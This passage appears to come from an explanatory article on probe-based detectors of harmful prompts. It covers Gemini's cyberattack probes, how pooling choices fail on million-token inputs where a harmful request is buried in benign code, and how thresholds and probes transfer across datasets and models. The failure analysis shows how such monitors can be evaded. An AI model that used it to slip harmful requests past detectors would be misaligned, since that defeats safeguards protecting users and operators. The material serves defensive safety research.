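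False alarms matter less if the detector is only a first filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. When a probe was uncertain about a prompt, a larger language model made the final decision. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

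Under the bell-curve assumption, a spline classifier with a ROC-AUC of 89.80% would catch about 70% of harmful prompts at a 10% false-positive rate. In the example, it would forward 70 harmful and 990 harmless prompts, about 11% of the traffic, and miss the other 30 harmful prompts.

### Long inputs

Balestriero and colleagues cut every text off at 1,024 tokens, but current models accept inputs hundreds of times longer. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on coding prompts of up to about a million tokens, some with a harmful request hidden among harmless code. The way each probe pooled its scores over the tokens made an enormous difference:

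| Pooling method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| highest token score, for each of 20 learned scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| highest weighted average over any 10 tokens in a row | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the token scores dilutes a short harmful request until the detector misses it. Taking the maximum catches it, but a long harmless text also has many tokens that could score high by accident. The second row shows the worst case, and another version of the same design flagged only 7.8% of harmless prompts. Training on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the resources.

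Spline features combine averages with minimums and maximums, so they have both problems. In the earlier example, a 20-token insertion raised the maximum share of open gates in a 1,000-token document to about 48.7%. In a harmless 900,000-token document with the same spread, the maximum would already be about 49.7% by chance, so the insertion usually wouldn't change it. The insertion would raise the mean by only about 0.0001 percentage points.

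Classifiers with input limits are usually run on a long text in pieces, keeping the highest score, but this produces more false alarms as the text gets longer. A text of 900,000 tokens has 879 stretches of 1,024 tokens. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, nearly every harmless text of that length would trigger one. To keep the rate at 1% per text, the classifier could raise a false alarm on only about one stretch in 87,000. Nobody has measured how much toxic text a classifier using spline features would detect at a threshold that strict.

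### New data and new models

A threshold that works on one collection of texts can fail on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench. XSTest has 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

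The spline features would probably have the same problem, since they vary strongly with the source and length of a text. An operator can set the false-alarm rate using a sample of harmless texts from the service. With 10,000 of them, a 1% target means about 100 false alarms, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about a tenth of its value. Measuring the share of toxic texts the detector catches still requires labelled toxic examples from the same service.

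A probe may rank prompts about as well after its model is replaced by a successor. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its original model, one fine-tuned on another model's reasoning and one trained to follow instructions. Across four model families, the ROC-AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. However, false alarms were more common on the reasoning models, where the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound alarming.

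A spline classifier might transfer even better. If further training rotated all the token vectors and gate rows together, every pre-activation would stay the same, and so would each layer's seven features, but a probe's fixed direction wouldn't rotate. Real training doesn't move everything together, so this is only a reason to test transfer. Although no published experiment has done either, a researcher could train a spline classifier on a base model and test it on the model's successors, or train on Llama-2-7B and test on Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers and therefore the same 224 features.
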